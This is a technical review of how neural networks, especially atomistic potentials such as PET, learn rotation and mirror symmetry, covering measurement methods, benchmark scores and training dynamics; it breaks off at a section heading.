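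Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two force vectors, is easy to compute but can make errors look small. A value of 0.99 means the vectors are 8° apart, and if they have equal length, they differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or 14% of the force. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a network whose forces double in some orientations but keep the right direction scores 1.

The Lie derivative, which Gruver and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2022, measures how fast the turned-back prediction changes as the input starts to rotate. They average the squared rate over the data to get the local equivariance error. Because the chain rule splits the derivative into a contribution from each layer, they could trace much of the error in image classifiers to aliasing in ordinary layers, including the activation functions.

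The Lie derivative measures how steeply the energy changes with rotation, not the size of the variation. For the toy energy it is −4ε sin 4θ, which is zero at θ = 0 even though the energy depends on orientation. Its square averages 8ε² over all orientations. If the ripple were ε cos 8θ instead, that average would be 32ε², but the equivariance error A would be the same. If the Lie derivative is zero for every structure and every axis, the network is exactly symmetric under rotation. The derivative can't test inversion, because an inversion can't be built from small rotations.

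All these calculations, apart from the channel decomposition, need a rule for how the output should transform. The rule for energies and forces is known from physics, but a tester has to guess the rule for hidden layers. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) compared four networks on sets of points in a plane, using a normalized version of the Lie derivative that assumed the wrong rule for the hidden features. An exactly equivariant network got the worst result, 1.00, and an untrained one got the best, 0.25. The untrained network did well because its features hardly responded to the input, as in the zero-prediction problem.

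*LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) looks for the symmetry itself. For every data point, the method sets up the condition that an unknown small linear transformation leaves the output unchanged. These conditions form a set of linear equations, and the transformations that nearly solve them are the symmetries the network has learned. In a test on a function of two five-dimensional vectors, the method recovered the rotations without being given them in advance. But it covers only invariance, because the condition requires an unchanged output. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to a network whose output rotated exactly as it should, it found no symmetry.

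Schlesinger and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require knowing how the features should change when the input is rotated. If a layer is equivariant, its outputs for the original and rotated inputs determine each other exactly. The normalized mutual information between them, which measures how far each determines the other, must then be 1. The researchers checked this on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4×4 pixels. A filter that respects quarter turns scored 1 at every angle. Another, which detects edges in one direction, scored 0.195 at 90° but 1 at 180°, where its output only changes sign.

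A score below 1 rules out equivariance, but a layer can score 1 without being equivariant in any useful sense. Any layer that preserves all the information in its input scores 1, because one can recover the input from the output, rotate it, and compute the new output. The rule connecting the two outputs can be arbitrarily complicated. The method also fails for ordinary networks, because their outputs are continuous and nearly every one is unique. Even randomly shuffled pairs of outputs then seem to determine one another.

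For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which compares the pattern of similarities among many examples before and after rotation. If the hidden features are only rotated or reflected in feature space, the pattern stays the same and CKA is 1. CKA can understate or overstate how well a network respects rotation. When they relabelled a filter's outputs without losing any information, CKA dropped to 0.04 while mutual information stayed at its maximum. CKA is also largely insensitive to errors from aliasing.

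### Why one model can score 0.000 and still have a negligible error

Hänseroth and Dreßler applied fourteen tests to 64 pretrained potentials. None of the tests needs a quantum calculation, because each checks a property that every true energy function has, such as rotation symmetry, mirror symmetry or energy conservation. Each test measures the deviation d from the exact answer and converts it to a score, exp(−d/λ), where λ is a fixed scale, so a deviation equal to λ scores 0.37. The overall score is the geometric mean of the applicable tests' scores, so one very low score lowers it sharply.

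The rotation test uses a cluster of 13 atoms of a single element, cut from the element's crystal. It compares the original cluster with eight randomly rotated copies and averages two differences: d_E, the change in the total energy, and d_F, the length of the difference between the forces after rotation, with all 39 force components taken together. The score is

exp[−(d_E / 10⁻³ eV + d_F / 10⁻³ eV/Å)],

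averaged over ten elements. Hänseroth and Dreßler choose the axis and the angle uniformly, which doesn't make all orientations equally likely. About 17% of their rotations are smaller than 30°, against less than 1% for truly uniform ones, so the test is slightly lenient.

Most models with built-in rotation symmetry score above 0.98, including MACE and GRACE at 1.000. PET, Orb and AllScAIP, which have to learn the symmetry, score 0.000. Rounding can't explain the gap, because SevenNet, which has built-in symmetry, runs in single precision like most of the 64 models and still typically scores 0.995.

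However, the two EquiformerV2 models score 0.05 and 0.02, even though their architecture sorts features into symmetry channels. Hänseroth and Dreßler don't discuss this. A likely cause is the network's activation step, which evaluates features at a finite number of points on a sphere and can cause aliasing. If so, a design that is equivariant in theory can lose some of its symmetry when implemented.

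Domina and colleagues call PET's equivariance errors negligible compared with its accuracy. Hänseroth and Dreßler instead measure absolute differences against a fixed 1 meV (a thousandth of an eV) for energy or 1 meV/Å for forces, however accurate the model is. On their scale, a force difference of 10 meV/Å scores exp(−10), or about 0.00005, even if the energy doesn't change. For comparison, the best of three models they fine-tuned on a layered crystal had an average force error of 55 meV/Å.

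The share of the loss due to orientation can be converted into a score. For example, a network might have a root-mean-square error of 30 meV/Å in each force component, with orientation accounting for 0.1% of the squared error, the share Shen and colleagues measured for EScAIP, an earlier network by two of AllScAIP's designers. Its equivariance error is then 0.95 meV/Å per component, or 5.9 meV/Å over 39 components (a factor of √39). Comparing two imperfect predictions with each other, instead of one with the average, adds a factor of √2 and brings the total to 8.4 meV/Å. This scores 0.0002, which appears in the table as 0.000. By Shen and colleagues' measure, the same network would gain almost nothing from perfect symmetry.

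PET's deviation is larger than that. The larger of the two PET models, PET-OAM-XL, has an overall score of 0.11. Given its other thirteen scores, its rotation score must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹², so d_E and d_F, in units of the scale, added up to at least 24 for every element. If all of this came from the forces, the equivariance error would be just under 3 meV/Å per component, which is still small compared with typical force errors. But 24 is a lower limit, and the test clips scores at 10⁻¹², so we can't tell from the published scores how much larger the deviation might be.

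How to judge the equivariance error depends on the use. Someone who wants accurate forces on average can compare it with the model's total error. Someone who relies on two orientations of a crystal having exactly the same energy needs an absolute limit, set by the smallest energy difference that matters in the application. The fixed scale of 10⁻³ is strict. A 13-atom cluster whose energy shifts by 1 meV per atom on rotation has a total shift of 13 meV and scores about 0.000002 on energy alone.

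Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend rotational augmentation as a known remedy that takes little effort, but PET already trains this way and still scores 0.000. They also suggest using the rotation score to verify that augmentation has worked, but the score is too insensitive for a model that scores this low. Halving a combined deviation from 40 to 20 would be a real improvement, yet the score would only rise from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁹, and both values appear as 0.000 in the table. The raw differences d_E and d_F would show the change.

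## What training on rotated examples teaches a network

Researchers have also measured symmetry repeatedly during training, which shows how soon a network learns rotational symmetry and which layers are responsible.

### The orientation error falls within a few thousand steps

Shen and colleagues tracked the share of the loss due to orientation in three networks, using structures held out of training. The networks were EScAIP, Proteína and VoxMol, which removes noise from a density of atoms on a cubic grid.

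| | EScAIP | Proteína | VoxMol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | forces on atoms | velocities that turn noise into a protein | density without the noise |
| Weights | 6 million | 60 million | 111 million |
| Training structures | 950,000 | 225,000 | 1.1 million |
| Rotated copies in training | no | yes | yes |
| Share at the early low point | 0.1% | below 1% | 2% |
| Share later in training | 0.006% | 0.04% to 6% | 5% to 10% |

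All three reached the low point within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. The number of different structures had little effect on how long this took. With the full set of proteins, Proteína reached the low point 4% of the way through its first pass, after about 9,000 examples. With only about 225 proteins, it took 53 passes, or about 12,000 examples. If the network had to learn the orientations of each protein separately, the larger set would have taken far longer.

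The headline figure of 2% or less applies to this low point, not to the finished networks. VoxMol's share rose back to between 5% and 10% by step 50,000, because its other errors kept falling after the orientation error had levelled off. Proteína's final share depends on the noise left in the input. It is 0.04% for pure noise and about 6% when the structure is nearly complete. The samples are also small, with 64 molecules for EScAIP and 24 proteins for Proteína.

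Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the lower condition number of the orientation part of the loss. It was lower by a factor of 1,000 for EScAIP, but only about 100 for Proteína and 10 for VoxMol. Since VoxMol's share fell about as early as EScAIP's, conditioning is probably not the whole explanation. They also computed these numbers only at step 500 and only for weights near the output.

EScAIP is a special case because its architecture supplies most of the symmetry. It computes each component of the force on an atom as

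f_k = Σₑ e_k (**w**_k · **h**ₑ), for k = x, y, z.

The sum runs over the arrows **e** from the atom to its neighbours. **h**ₑ is a list of hidden numbers that rotation doesn't change, and each axis k has its own list of weights, **w**_k. If the three lists of weights are equal, the force is a sum of arrows multiplied by numbers that rotation doesn't change, so it turns exactly with the molecule. EScAIP therefore only has to learn to make the three lists equal to handle rotation. During training, the orientation part of the loss had a correlation of 0.94 with the lists' deviation from their average.

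EScAIP trains without rotated copies, so each molecule appeared in only one orientation, even in the run with 500 molecules. That was enough, presumably because the molecules face in different directions and the forces along x, y and z all follow the same rule. With so few molecules, the data differ by chance between the axes, which may be why the orientation error rose again late in the runs with 500 and 5,000 molecules. Proteína and VoxMol are better evidence of what augmentation teaches, since neither has this advantage.

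### PET's forces begin as scalars

Domina and colleagues trained PET from scratch for 2,000 epochs (full passes through the training data) on MAD-1.5, a deliberately diverse collection of atomic structures. The network predicted energies, direct forces and direct stresses, and the researchers split each output into symmetry channels during training. Direct outputs are the harder test because a direct force starts out as three ordinary numbers, and the network has to learn to make them rotate as a vector when the structure rotates.

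For about the first 20 epochs they didn't. With random weights, PET's outputs lie mostly in the scalar channel, with almost nothing above ℓ = 2 or in the pseudotensor channels. A purely scalar "force" is three numbers that don't change when the molecule rotates, so the predicted force always points in the same direction in the laboratory. Under random rotations, the true force on each atom points in every direction equally often and averages to zero, so the scalar prediction with the lowest squared error is zero for every atom.

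Then the scalar part of the forces abruptly dropped and the ℓ = 1 channel became dominant. Finer patterns and pseudotensor channels also jumped at that moment but stayed much weaker. At the same time, the non-scalar part of the energy fell to almost nothing. The ℓ = 2 part of the stress appeared only around epoch 200, and there were no more jumps after that. Each output gradually concentrated in its correct channels, while its total error and equivariance error fell together.

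This order is consistent with PET's inputs. Distances are scalars and displacements are vectors, so the network must combine vector components to build an ℓ = 2 pattern. Domina and colleagues attribute the early preference for low orders partly to this encoding. The standard PET fails completely on at least one target of much higher order.

The final median ratios of equivariance error to total error (10% for energies, 31% for direct forces and 26% for direct stresses) fit this history. Energies have the lowest ratio, as one would expect from a network that favours scalars before training. For forces, the orientation share of the squared error is close to VoxMol's late share and well above 2%, so a network can learn most of rotation early and still have a noticeable orientation error when training stops. The stress ratio might have fallen with more training, because that output started late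 and had not fully converged.

### Inside PET, the last layer does much of the filtering

The same channel analysis works on hidden layers. PET's geometric inputs contain only scalars and vectors, and training doesn't change that. A small network first processes each neighbour separately. It creates finer patterns but cannot create pseudotensors, because a cross product needs two different vectors and a triple product needs three.

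Pseudotensors become possible in the attention layers, where PET combines information from several neighbours. They appear mainly in the edge features, the tokens that describe pairs of atoms and carry messages between them, and are weak even there. Finer patterns also grow in these layers, and the messages carry both these patterns and the pseudotensors into the second round of processing, which otherwise looks much like the first.

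PET then pools the results of both rounds into one set of features that all its outputs share. Pooling suppresses the channels above ℓ = 2 and all the pseudotensors, leaving a strong scalar part. A separate small network for each output then builds a richer mixture of channels from these shared features, most visibly for forces. The final readout is linear. It multiplies each of 128 features by a weight and adds the results.

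A weighted sum can cancel a pattern that is present in its inputs, though it can't create one that is missing from all of them. Suppose two features vary with the angle θ of a molecule as cos θ + 0.3 cos 2θ and cos θ − 0.3 cos 2θ. Neither is a pure ℓ = 1 pattern, but their average is, because the cos 2θ terms cancel and leave cos θ.

PET's near-symmetry is therefore mostly a property of its output. The last hidden features still contain significant contributions from channels that the output doesn't need, and the readout weights cancel most of them. Ordinary training finds these weights quite well. Refitting them with an explicit penalty on orientation error improved energies and forces only modestly.

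PET can use high angular orders but mostly doesn't. Domina and colleagues take this as support for the common practice of stopping at ℓ = 1 or 2 inside equivariant potentials. They also suggest that designers of these potentials try higher orders for edge features, where PET does use them.

Not every network removes the finer patterns in its last layers. The same researchers analyzed PoLAr-MAE, which classifies points along particle tracks in a neutrino detector and also trains on random rotations. Its transformer blocks progressively damp these patterns, but its last layers bring some of them back.

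### Could the hidden features follow a rule nobody has found?

A hidden layer with several channels can still preserve the symmetry, since equivariant networks also use several channels. The designers of an equivariant network know which number belongs to which channel and how each must change under rotation. PET's hidden features have no such rule built in, but training could in principle have produced one.

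Bökman and Kahl, in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, show that a network can be equivariant as a whole without every layer being equivariant. They conjecture that convolutional image networks trained to be equivariant will have equivariant layers anyway. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove a related result for networks that are exactly equivariant and "identifiable", meaning roughly that the function a network computes determines its weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering hidden units. Any such network can be given weights that compute the same function and make every layer equivariant under some transformation of its hidden values. PET is only approximately equivariant, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

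At least one small network does learn a simple rule. In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) trained an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on synthetic images. A single matrix could describe how its hidden activations transformed.

The evidence from the molecular networks is less clear. Shen and colleagues compared VoxMol's hidden features for a rotated molecule with the rotated features of the original. The median cosine similarity was 0.6, about the same as between two different molecules (0.58), and they conclude that the features are not equivariant. But the test assumes one particular rule for how the features change when the molecule rotates, so it would miss equivariance under any other rule. For Proteína, they argue that the last hidden features must be nearly equivariant because a single linear layer maps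 them to a nearly equivariant output. This doesn't follow, because a linear layer can cancel the non-equivariant part of its input, as PET shows.

### A transformer that starts from raw coordinates

PET still has a good deal of built-in geometry, such as displacements and a cutoff distance. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed nearly all of it. They used the architecture of the language model LLaMA2 and gave it each atom's element and raw x, y and z coordinates, plus the molecule's charge and spin. No cutoff limits which atoms can influence each other.

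The largest version had a billion weights and trained on 4 million structures from OMol25, a collection of DFT calculations on molecules. Training had two stages, both with rotational augmentation. In the first, the network received each molecule as a sequence of tokens, with positions, forces and energies sorted into bins, and learned to predict the next token as a language model does. In the second, it learned to predict the energy and the direct forces as continuous numbers.

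On average, the forces predicted for a rotated molecule had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the forces predicted for the original molecule and then rotated. This rules out gross failure, but cosine similarity is a loose test. We can't compare this network directly with PET without its equivariance error as a fraction of its total force error.

The second test was whether the network could learn that the order of the atoms doesn't matter. In its second stage the network ignores order by construction, so Kreiman and colleagues broke that symmetry by adding positional embeddings, numbers that encode each token's position in the sequence. Shuffling the atoms then changed the predicted total energy by less than 5 meV on average, which is under 5% of the model's error against DFT. A network can evidently learn this symmetry without seeing anything close to all the orderings. The researchers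 don't recommend relying on that in practice, because the symmetry is so easy to build in.

It may seem odd that a network fed with raw coordinates can ignore orientation at all. A construction in the paper shows one way. Attention computes a score for each pair of atoms as the dot product of two lists of numbers. If the list for atom i contains its position **r**ᵢ, the number 1 and the squared length |**r**ᵢ|², suitable weights make the score equal to

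−σ(|**r**ᵢ|² + |**r**ⱼ|² − 2**r**ᵢ·**r**ⱼ) = −σ|**r**ᵢ − **r**ⱼ|²,

where σ is a positive constant. This depends only on the distance between the atoms, so neither a rotation nor a shift of the whole molecule changes it. An earlier layer would have to supply the squared length. The construction proves that such weights exist, but not that training finds them.

Kreiman and colleagues also offer this explanation for how attention between two atoms in the trained network falls off with distance r, roughly as 1/r² in early layers and 1/r in later ones. They compare this with electrostatic forces, which fall off as 1/r², and electrostatic energies, which fall off as 1/r. Attention scores are neither forces nor energies, so the match could be a coincidence, and in some parts of the network attention increases with distance. A controlled experiment gives better support. The researchers trained small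 transformers on artificial energies that fell off as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, and the exponent of the attention rose with the true exponent. The two exponents were far apart when the model was small and had little data, but they got closer as model size and data increased.

### What image networks had already shown

Olah and colleagues (2020) showed in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that image networks learn several transformed copies of the same feature, joined by symmetric patterns of weights. A network might have one detector for a curve facing up and others for the same curve facing left, right and down. When the picture turns by 90°, the activity moves from one detector to the next. A test for features that stay the same under rotation would miss this learned rule.

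They found these copies by inspecting networks by hand. Gruver and colleagues later used the Lie derivative to compare the equivariance of 410 trained image classifiers. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in a picture, which is meant to give them translation symmetry. Vision transformers lack this design, but among networks of similar accuracy, neither type was clearly more equivariant to shifts. Rotations showed the same trend. More accurate networks of both types tended to be more equivariant.

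These classifiers differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from the overall trend what causes it. Comparisons within one architecture are more informative. In those, adding weights, adding data or improving the training recipe each reduced the equivariance error for shifts, often by more than redesigning a layer to suppress aliasing did. One improved recipe relied heavily on blending training images or pasting parts of one into another, which has no obvious connection to symmetry.

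Gruver and colleagues took a large transformer pretrained on ordinary pictures and trained it further on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits. Six networks with rotation symmetry built into their design had error rates between 0.68% and 2.28%, and the transformer beat four of them. The researchers still expected building symmetry into a network to be very valuable for molecules, where the symmetry is exact.

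Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, rotated images by a quarter turn and checked whether each hidden feature then matched a rotated version of some feature in the same layer. Training a small convolutional network on rotated digits made no visible difference to rotation equivariance in its early and middle layers. Even without this training, those layers were fairly equivariant, mostly because they contained rotated copies of the same feature. A difference appeared only near the output, after a layer that averages over the whole image.

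The networks with the most rotation equivariance near the output tended to have the least in their hidden layers. A vision transformer, for instance, scored highest when measured after the averaging layer but below the convolutional networks when measured before it. Similarly, PET's output is much more equivariant than the features that produce it.

However, augmentation can also make hidden layers more equivariant. When Bruintjes and colleagues trained a network on randomly cropped pictures, equivariance to shifts increased from the middle layers onward. Pasting pieces of pictures together did not increase it, and lowered it in the middle layers. This part of the better training recipe may therefore not be what made the classifiers more equivariant.

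Bruintjes and colleagues also found more equivariance to shifts inside narrow networks than inside wide ones. They suggest that a network with few features may have to use them more economically. This doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit of size, because Gruver and colleagues measured the final output, where the narrow and wide networks were about equally invariant. Bruintjes and colleagues also tested only quarter turns and shifts by whole pixels, which miss the aliasing errors that the Lie derivative detects.

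Later work examines where in the network and when in training this happens. *A Circular Argument* (2025) studies vision transformers that can learn how strongly each layer responds to position. When trained on ordinary photographs, they learned to respond less to position in later layers. Schlesinger and colleagues track every layer through every epoch, and include tasks such as colouring a black-and-white picture, where the output should rotate with the input.

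A large modern network doesn't automatically learn rotation symmetry. *EquiVLA* (2026) reports a test of GR00T N1.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions and has no built-in rotation symmetry. Across 500 scenes rotated in steps of 45°, its equivariance error was 27 times that of a version modified to average over rotations. *EquiVLA* attributes this to the missing constraint, but PET has no such constraint either. The robot model's training data is probably at least as important.

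## Symmetries and outputs that networks learn late or not at all

Energies, forces and stresses involve angular orders no higher than 2, close to the distances and displacements that PET receives. Domina and colleagues trained PET on two other quantities that chemists want to predict but that are further from these inputs. PET learned one late and the other not at all.

### A quantity that changes sign in the mirror

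The late one was a pseudoscalar, a number that changes sign under inversion. For a molecule with atoms at positions **r**, it is

Q = Σ (**r**ᵢ − **r**ₗ) · [(**r**ⱼ − **r**ₗ) × (**r**ₖ − **r**ⱼ)],

where the sum runs over every set of four atoms i < j < k < l. Each term is six times the volume of the tetrahedron with those atoms at its corners, with a sign that depends on its handedness. Q has no chemical use, but it makes a clean test because it follows from the positions by simple arithmetic.

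The dataset contained 1,000 slightly distorted copies of one molecule, CHBrClF, in different orientations, with 800 used for training. Its carbon atom has four different neighbours, so the molecule and its mirror image are distinct. PET's augmentation includes inversion, which turns Q into −Q. A network that can't distinguish the molecule from its mirror image can do no better than predict zero for both.

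For about 120 epochs, the error barely changed. Then pseudotensor channels became active in the pooled features, the last hidden layer and the output, and both the total error and the equivariance error fell steeply. Domina and colleagues compare this with *grokking*, in which a network generalises long after memorising its training data. Here the training and validation errors fell together, so the network was slow to fit even the training data.

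The delay comes from how PET combines neighbours. Its attention layers give each neighbour a score and turn the scores into weights. In an untrained network, the scores are mostly scalar, with a direction-dependent part of small relative size ε. Domina and colleagues expand the weights in powers of ε. The ε term only sums contributions from single neighbours, so it contains no pseudotensors. The ε² term multiplies contributions from two neighbours, which allows a cross product (a pseudovector). The ε³ term multiplies contributions from three, which allows a triple product (a pseudoscalar). If ε is 0.1, the pseudoscalar part starts at about a thousandth of the scalar part.

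A weak signal also produces a weak gradient. Suppose a model must output the number 1 as the product of three weights that all start at 0.1, so its first output is 0.001. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, which is 0.01 at first. With squared error, the output needs about 10 units of training time to reach 0.9, and halfway through it is still below 0.01. A model with a single weight, whose first output is also 0.001, reaches 0.9 in 2.3 units. The loss of the three-weight model therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops. Domina and colleagues describe the same process in PET, where pseudotensor features grow slowly until they are strong enough to amplify themselves.

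PET did learn Q without any change to its design. But Q is about as simple as a pseudoscalar can be, and those of practical interest may take longer to learn, such as circular dichroism, the difference in how strongly a molecule absorbs left- and right-handed light.

### A network that learns to predict zero

The output that PET never learned was part of the electron density. Chemists can describe the density around each atom with standard patterns, each the product of a function of distance and an angular pattern of order ℓ. Domina and colleagues projected the DFT densities of organic molecules onto these patterns up to ℓ = 8, then trained PET to predict only the ℓ = 8 part, which has 17 components for each function of distance.

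The error stayed flat for all 2,000 epochs while the predictions shrank towards zero. The equivariance error also fell, as it must when predictions vanish, so it didn't reveal the failure. A simple safeguard is to divide the overall size of the predictions by that of the targets. This ratio went to zero here, but it settles near 1 when a network is learning.

Domina and colleagues then changed only the geometric inputs, replacing distances and displacements with *solid harmonics*, which are angular patterns multiplied by r^ℓ, where r is the distance to the neighbour. Solid harmonics take very little computation. PET's usual inputs are nearly equivalent to solid harmonics that stop at ℓ = 1.

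| Highest order in the inputs | Factors needed to reach ℓ = 8 | Result after 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard PET) | 8 | not learned |
| 2 | 4 | not learned |
| 4 | 2 | learned |
| 8 | 1 | learned |

The middle column follows from the rule that the order of a product of angular patterns is at most the sum of its factors' orders. In a plane, for example, cos 8θ = 2 cos² 4θ − 1, so squaring an order-4 pattern is enough to produce an order-8 one. Starting from cos θ requires the eighth power.

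In the toy model, a product of two weights takes about 3 units of time to reach 0.9, a product of four takes 50, and a product of eight takes about 170,000. This shows why a few extra factors can slow learning so much that it fails in practice. The figures don't predict PET's training time, because a real network can build fine patterns in stages and its activation functions produce some of them directly. PET's later layers can in principle generate patterns of any order, so the obstacle was training rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

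Solid harmonics don't solve the problem with pseudoscalars. Each one depends on a single neighbour and follows the ordinary parity rule, so the network still has to combine three neighbours to distinguish an arrangement from its mirror image.

### High orders are easier when the lower ones come with them

Few applications need only the ℓ = 8 part of a density. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET on more realistic targets, most of which combine several orders. They kept the standard inputs because solid harmonics made little difference.

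Their most demanding test of angular order used gold crystals with slightly displaced atoms. The target was part of the electronic Hamiltonian, the matrix that determines the electrons' energy levels, and it included orders from 0 to 6. Each network trained on a single 64-atom structure and predicted the target for 99 others. Most of the PET models had nearly the same relative error at every order above zero. The smallest model failed at order 6 when all orders shared one output head (the small network that turns PET's common features into a particular output). Giving each order its own head fixed this.

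Differences between the two tests may explain why this result seems to conflict with the ℓ = 8 failure. Abbott and colleagues used targets only up to ℓ = 6. Learning the lower orders may also build features that the network can multiply to produce the higher ones, whereas training on ℓ = 8 alone does not reward an ℓ = 4 pattern. This second explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it by, for example, adding the lower orders to the ℓ = 8 task.

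A network can also learn a high-order target without learning its symmetry well. Abbott and colleagues separated the equivariance error from the error that remains after averaging each prediction over all orientations. For molecular dipoles, polarizabilities (how easily an electric field distorts the electrons) and magnetic shieldings, which go no higher than ℓ = 2, the equivariance error was a minor part of the total. For electron densities, its share grew with angular order. When the network grew from 2.8 million to 65 million weights, the equivariance error at ℓ = 3 and 4 fell by a factor of three to four. The remaining error fell almost as much, so the equivariance error was still at least half the size of the remaining error. The squares of the two errors add up to the total squared error, so the equivariance error accounted for at least a fifth of that total at these orders.

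Whether that matters depends on what a chemist computes from the density. Abbott and colleagues predicted densities for molecules in 52 orientations and derived other properties from those densities. In their better density models, the median spread in total energy was at most about 1 meV per molecule. The energy is at a minimum at the correct density, so small errors in the density hardly change it. The dipole moment is directly proportional to the density, so the same errors affect it more. On molecules like those in the training data, its spread reached about half of the model's error.

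Abbott and colleagues' targets also included a realistic pseudotensor. The magnetic shielding at a nucleus, which determines its signal in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), is a 3×3 table that need not be symmetric. Its nine numbers split into a scalar, an ℓ = 2 part and a pseudovector. Earlier studies consistently found that the pseudovector was the hardest part to learn, even for constrained models, which also have to build it by combining ordinary vectors and tensors.

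PET learned the pseudovector part too. In the larger networks, using a separate head for each of the three parts reduced the equivariance error of each. For carbon nuclei the error fell by 13% to 25%, while training runs from different random weights differed by 7% to 13%. But even in the pseudovector's own head, ordinary tensor patterns dominated the last hidden features, and the readout had to remove them. The usual NMR measurement depends only on the scalar part, so errors in the pseudovector often go unnoticed. Abbott and colleagues list better learning of pseudotensors as an open problem for PET.

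### Mirror symmetry is often left to training

Pseudoscalars can also wrongly contribute to the energy predicted by a network that guarantees rotation symmetry but not mirror symmetry. Many designers accept this risk to save computation. According to Abbott and colleagues, keeping ordinary and pseudo features separate quadruples the computation needed for the basic multiplication in an equivariant network. They cite eSEN, an interatomic potential, as a network that guarantees only rotation symmetry and learns inversion symmetry through data augmentation.

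Inversion looks like the easiest symmetry to learn, since each structure has only two versions. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested this with a stress that must be zero. Their crystal has four atoms in a box-shaped cell with three different side lengths. It has two mirror planes, one perpendicular to x and one to y, so a half turn about z also leaves it unchanged.

The shear stress σ_xy tends to skew the cell in the x–y plane. Reflecting x into −x reverses the sign of σ_xy but leaves the crystal unchanged, so σ_xy must equal its own negative, which makes it zero. The half turn doesn't require σ_xy to be zero, because it reverses both x and y and the two signs cancel. A network with exact rotation symmetry can therefore still predict a nonzero σ_xy. The other two shear stresses, σ_xz and σ_yz, serve as controls because the half turn alone makes them zero.

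The test compares the predicted stress of the crystal with that of its inverted copy. The deviation is the difference between the crystal's stress and the average of the two, as a fraction of that average. A deviation of 0.1% gives a score of 0.37 on the exponential scale that Hänseroth and Dreßler use for all their tests. If a network has exact rotation symmetry, only σ_xy can contribute to the deviation. PET also has to learn rotation, so the other components can contribute too, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to learn reflections.

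| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| MACE, GRACE, NEP, MatterSim, DPA-2, DPA-3 | close to 1 |
| PET (two versions) | 0.03 and 0.30 |
| DPA-4 (Pro and Neo) | 0.04 and 0.22 |
| eSEN-30M (smaller and larger training set) | 0.04 and 0.15 |
| UMA | 0.13 to 0.18 |

Each score is an average over ten elements. A score of 0.30 means an average deviation of at least 0.12%, and a score of 0.03 means at least 0.35%. These errors are small, but a false shear always pushes in the same direction, so it can gradually skew a simulated crystal whose cell is free to change shape.

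Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude that large-scale training can teach mirror symmetry to a network that doesn't guarantee it, though the size of the training set alone doesn't predict whether it will. The first claim is doubtful because they don't say which of the high-scoring models lack the guarantee, and at least some have it. MACE tracks parity, and MatterSim uses distances and angles, which are the same in a mirror image. The high-scoring models' deviations from mirror symmetry are also at the level of rounding error, as expected from a built-in symmetry. A learned symmetry normally leaves larger deviations, as it does for rotation.

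The scores suggest that more data reduces the mirror error slowly, and that only a built-in guarantee brings it down to rounding error. MACE-MP-0 and the lower-scoring version of eSEN-30M were trained on the same collection of crystal structures, MPtrj, yet MACE-MP-0 scores 1.000 and eSEN-30M scores 0.04. More data seems to help within one design. The other version of eSEN-30M, whose training set was dozens of times larger, scores 0.15, which lowers the minimum average deviation from about 0.32% to 0.19%. But UMA, with roughly half a billion training structures, does no better. A user of an existing model can also bring the mirror error down to rounding error by averaging the model's predictions for a structure and its inverted copy, which doubles the computation.

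## Where the learned symmetry is weak, and what happens to it on unfamiliar inputs

A network's typical equivariance error can hide large differences between molecules. PET's predictions barely change with orientation for some molecules but change a lot for others, which tend to be molecules it predicts badly anyway.

### Badly predicted spectra change when the molecule turns

Abbott and colleagues found this pattern in infrared and Raman spectra, which show how strongly each vibration of a molecule interacts with light. The strength of an infrared peak depends on how fast the molecule's dipole moment changes as the atoms move along one vibration, and the strength of a Raman peak depends on how fast the polarizability changes. They trained PET to predict both quantities on about 1.49 million molecular structures, then computed spectra for 7,184 test molecules. They took the vibrations from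 DFT, so any error in a spectrum came from PET's dipoles or polarizabilities.

They scored each spectrum by the squared cosine similarity between the predicted and DFT curves, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was above 0.99. To test whether the few failures were related to rotation, they re-predicted the spectra that scored below 0.98 (63 infrared and 131 Raman, excluding molecules with mislabelled geometries) in 24 random orientations each. The median gap in score between the best and worst orientations was 0.018 for infrared and 0.025 for Raman, compared with 0.001 for 20 well-predicted spectra of each type.

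The score exaggerates this contrast somewhat because a squared cosine hardly responds to small changes near a perfect match. The same distortion can change a score of 0.95 about four times as much as a score of 0.997. This effect still leaves much of the difference unexplained.

The most extreme case was the Raman spectrum of 2,3,5,6-tetrafluoroaniline, a ring of six carbon atoms with four fluorines attached. Its score ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the molecule's orientation. Nearly all the variation came from the carbon bonded to the ring's only hydrogen.

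Sensitivity to orientation also helps locate the errors within a poor spectrum. In each spectrum with at least four strong peaks, Abbott and colleagues picked the strong peak whose predicted height was furthest from the DFT value. That peak was among the three most orientation-sensitive in 44 of 61 infrared spectra and 105 of 126 Raman spectra, compared with 14 and 57 expected by chance.

The link between error and sensitivity to orientation in these counts remained when the researchers changed how they measured sensitivity. They had divided each peak's variation across orientations by its average predicted height, which makes a peak that PET underestimates look both more wrong and more sensitive. The link was still there when they used the undivided variation, and also when they looked only at spectra whose worst peak was overestimated. In well-predicted spectra, however, it disappeared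 with the undivided variation. Variation across orientations can therefore help identify a serious error, but it doesn't rank the small errors in a good spectrum.

### Averaging over orientations seldom repairs the spectrum

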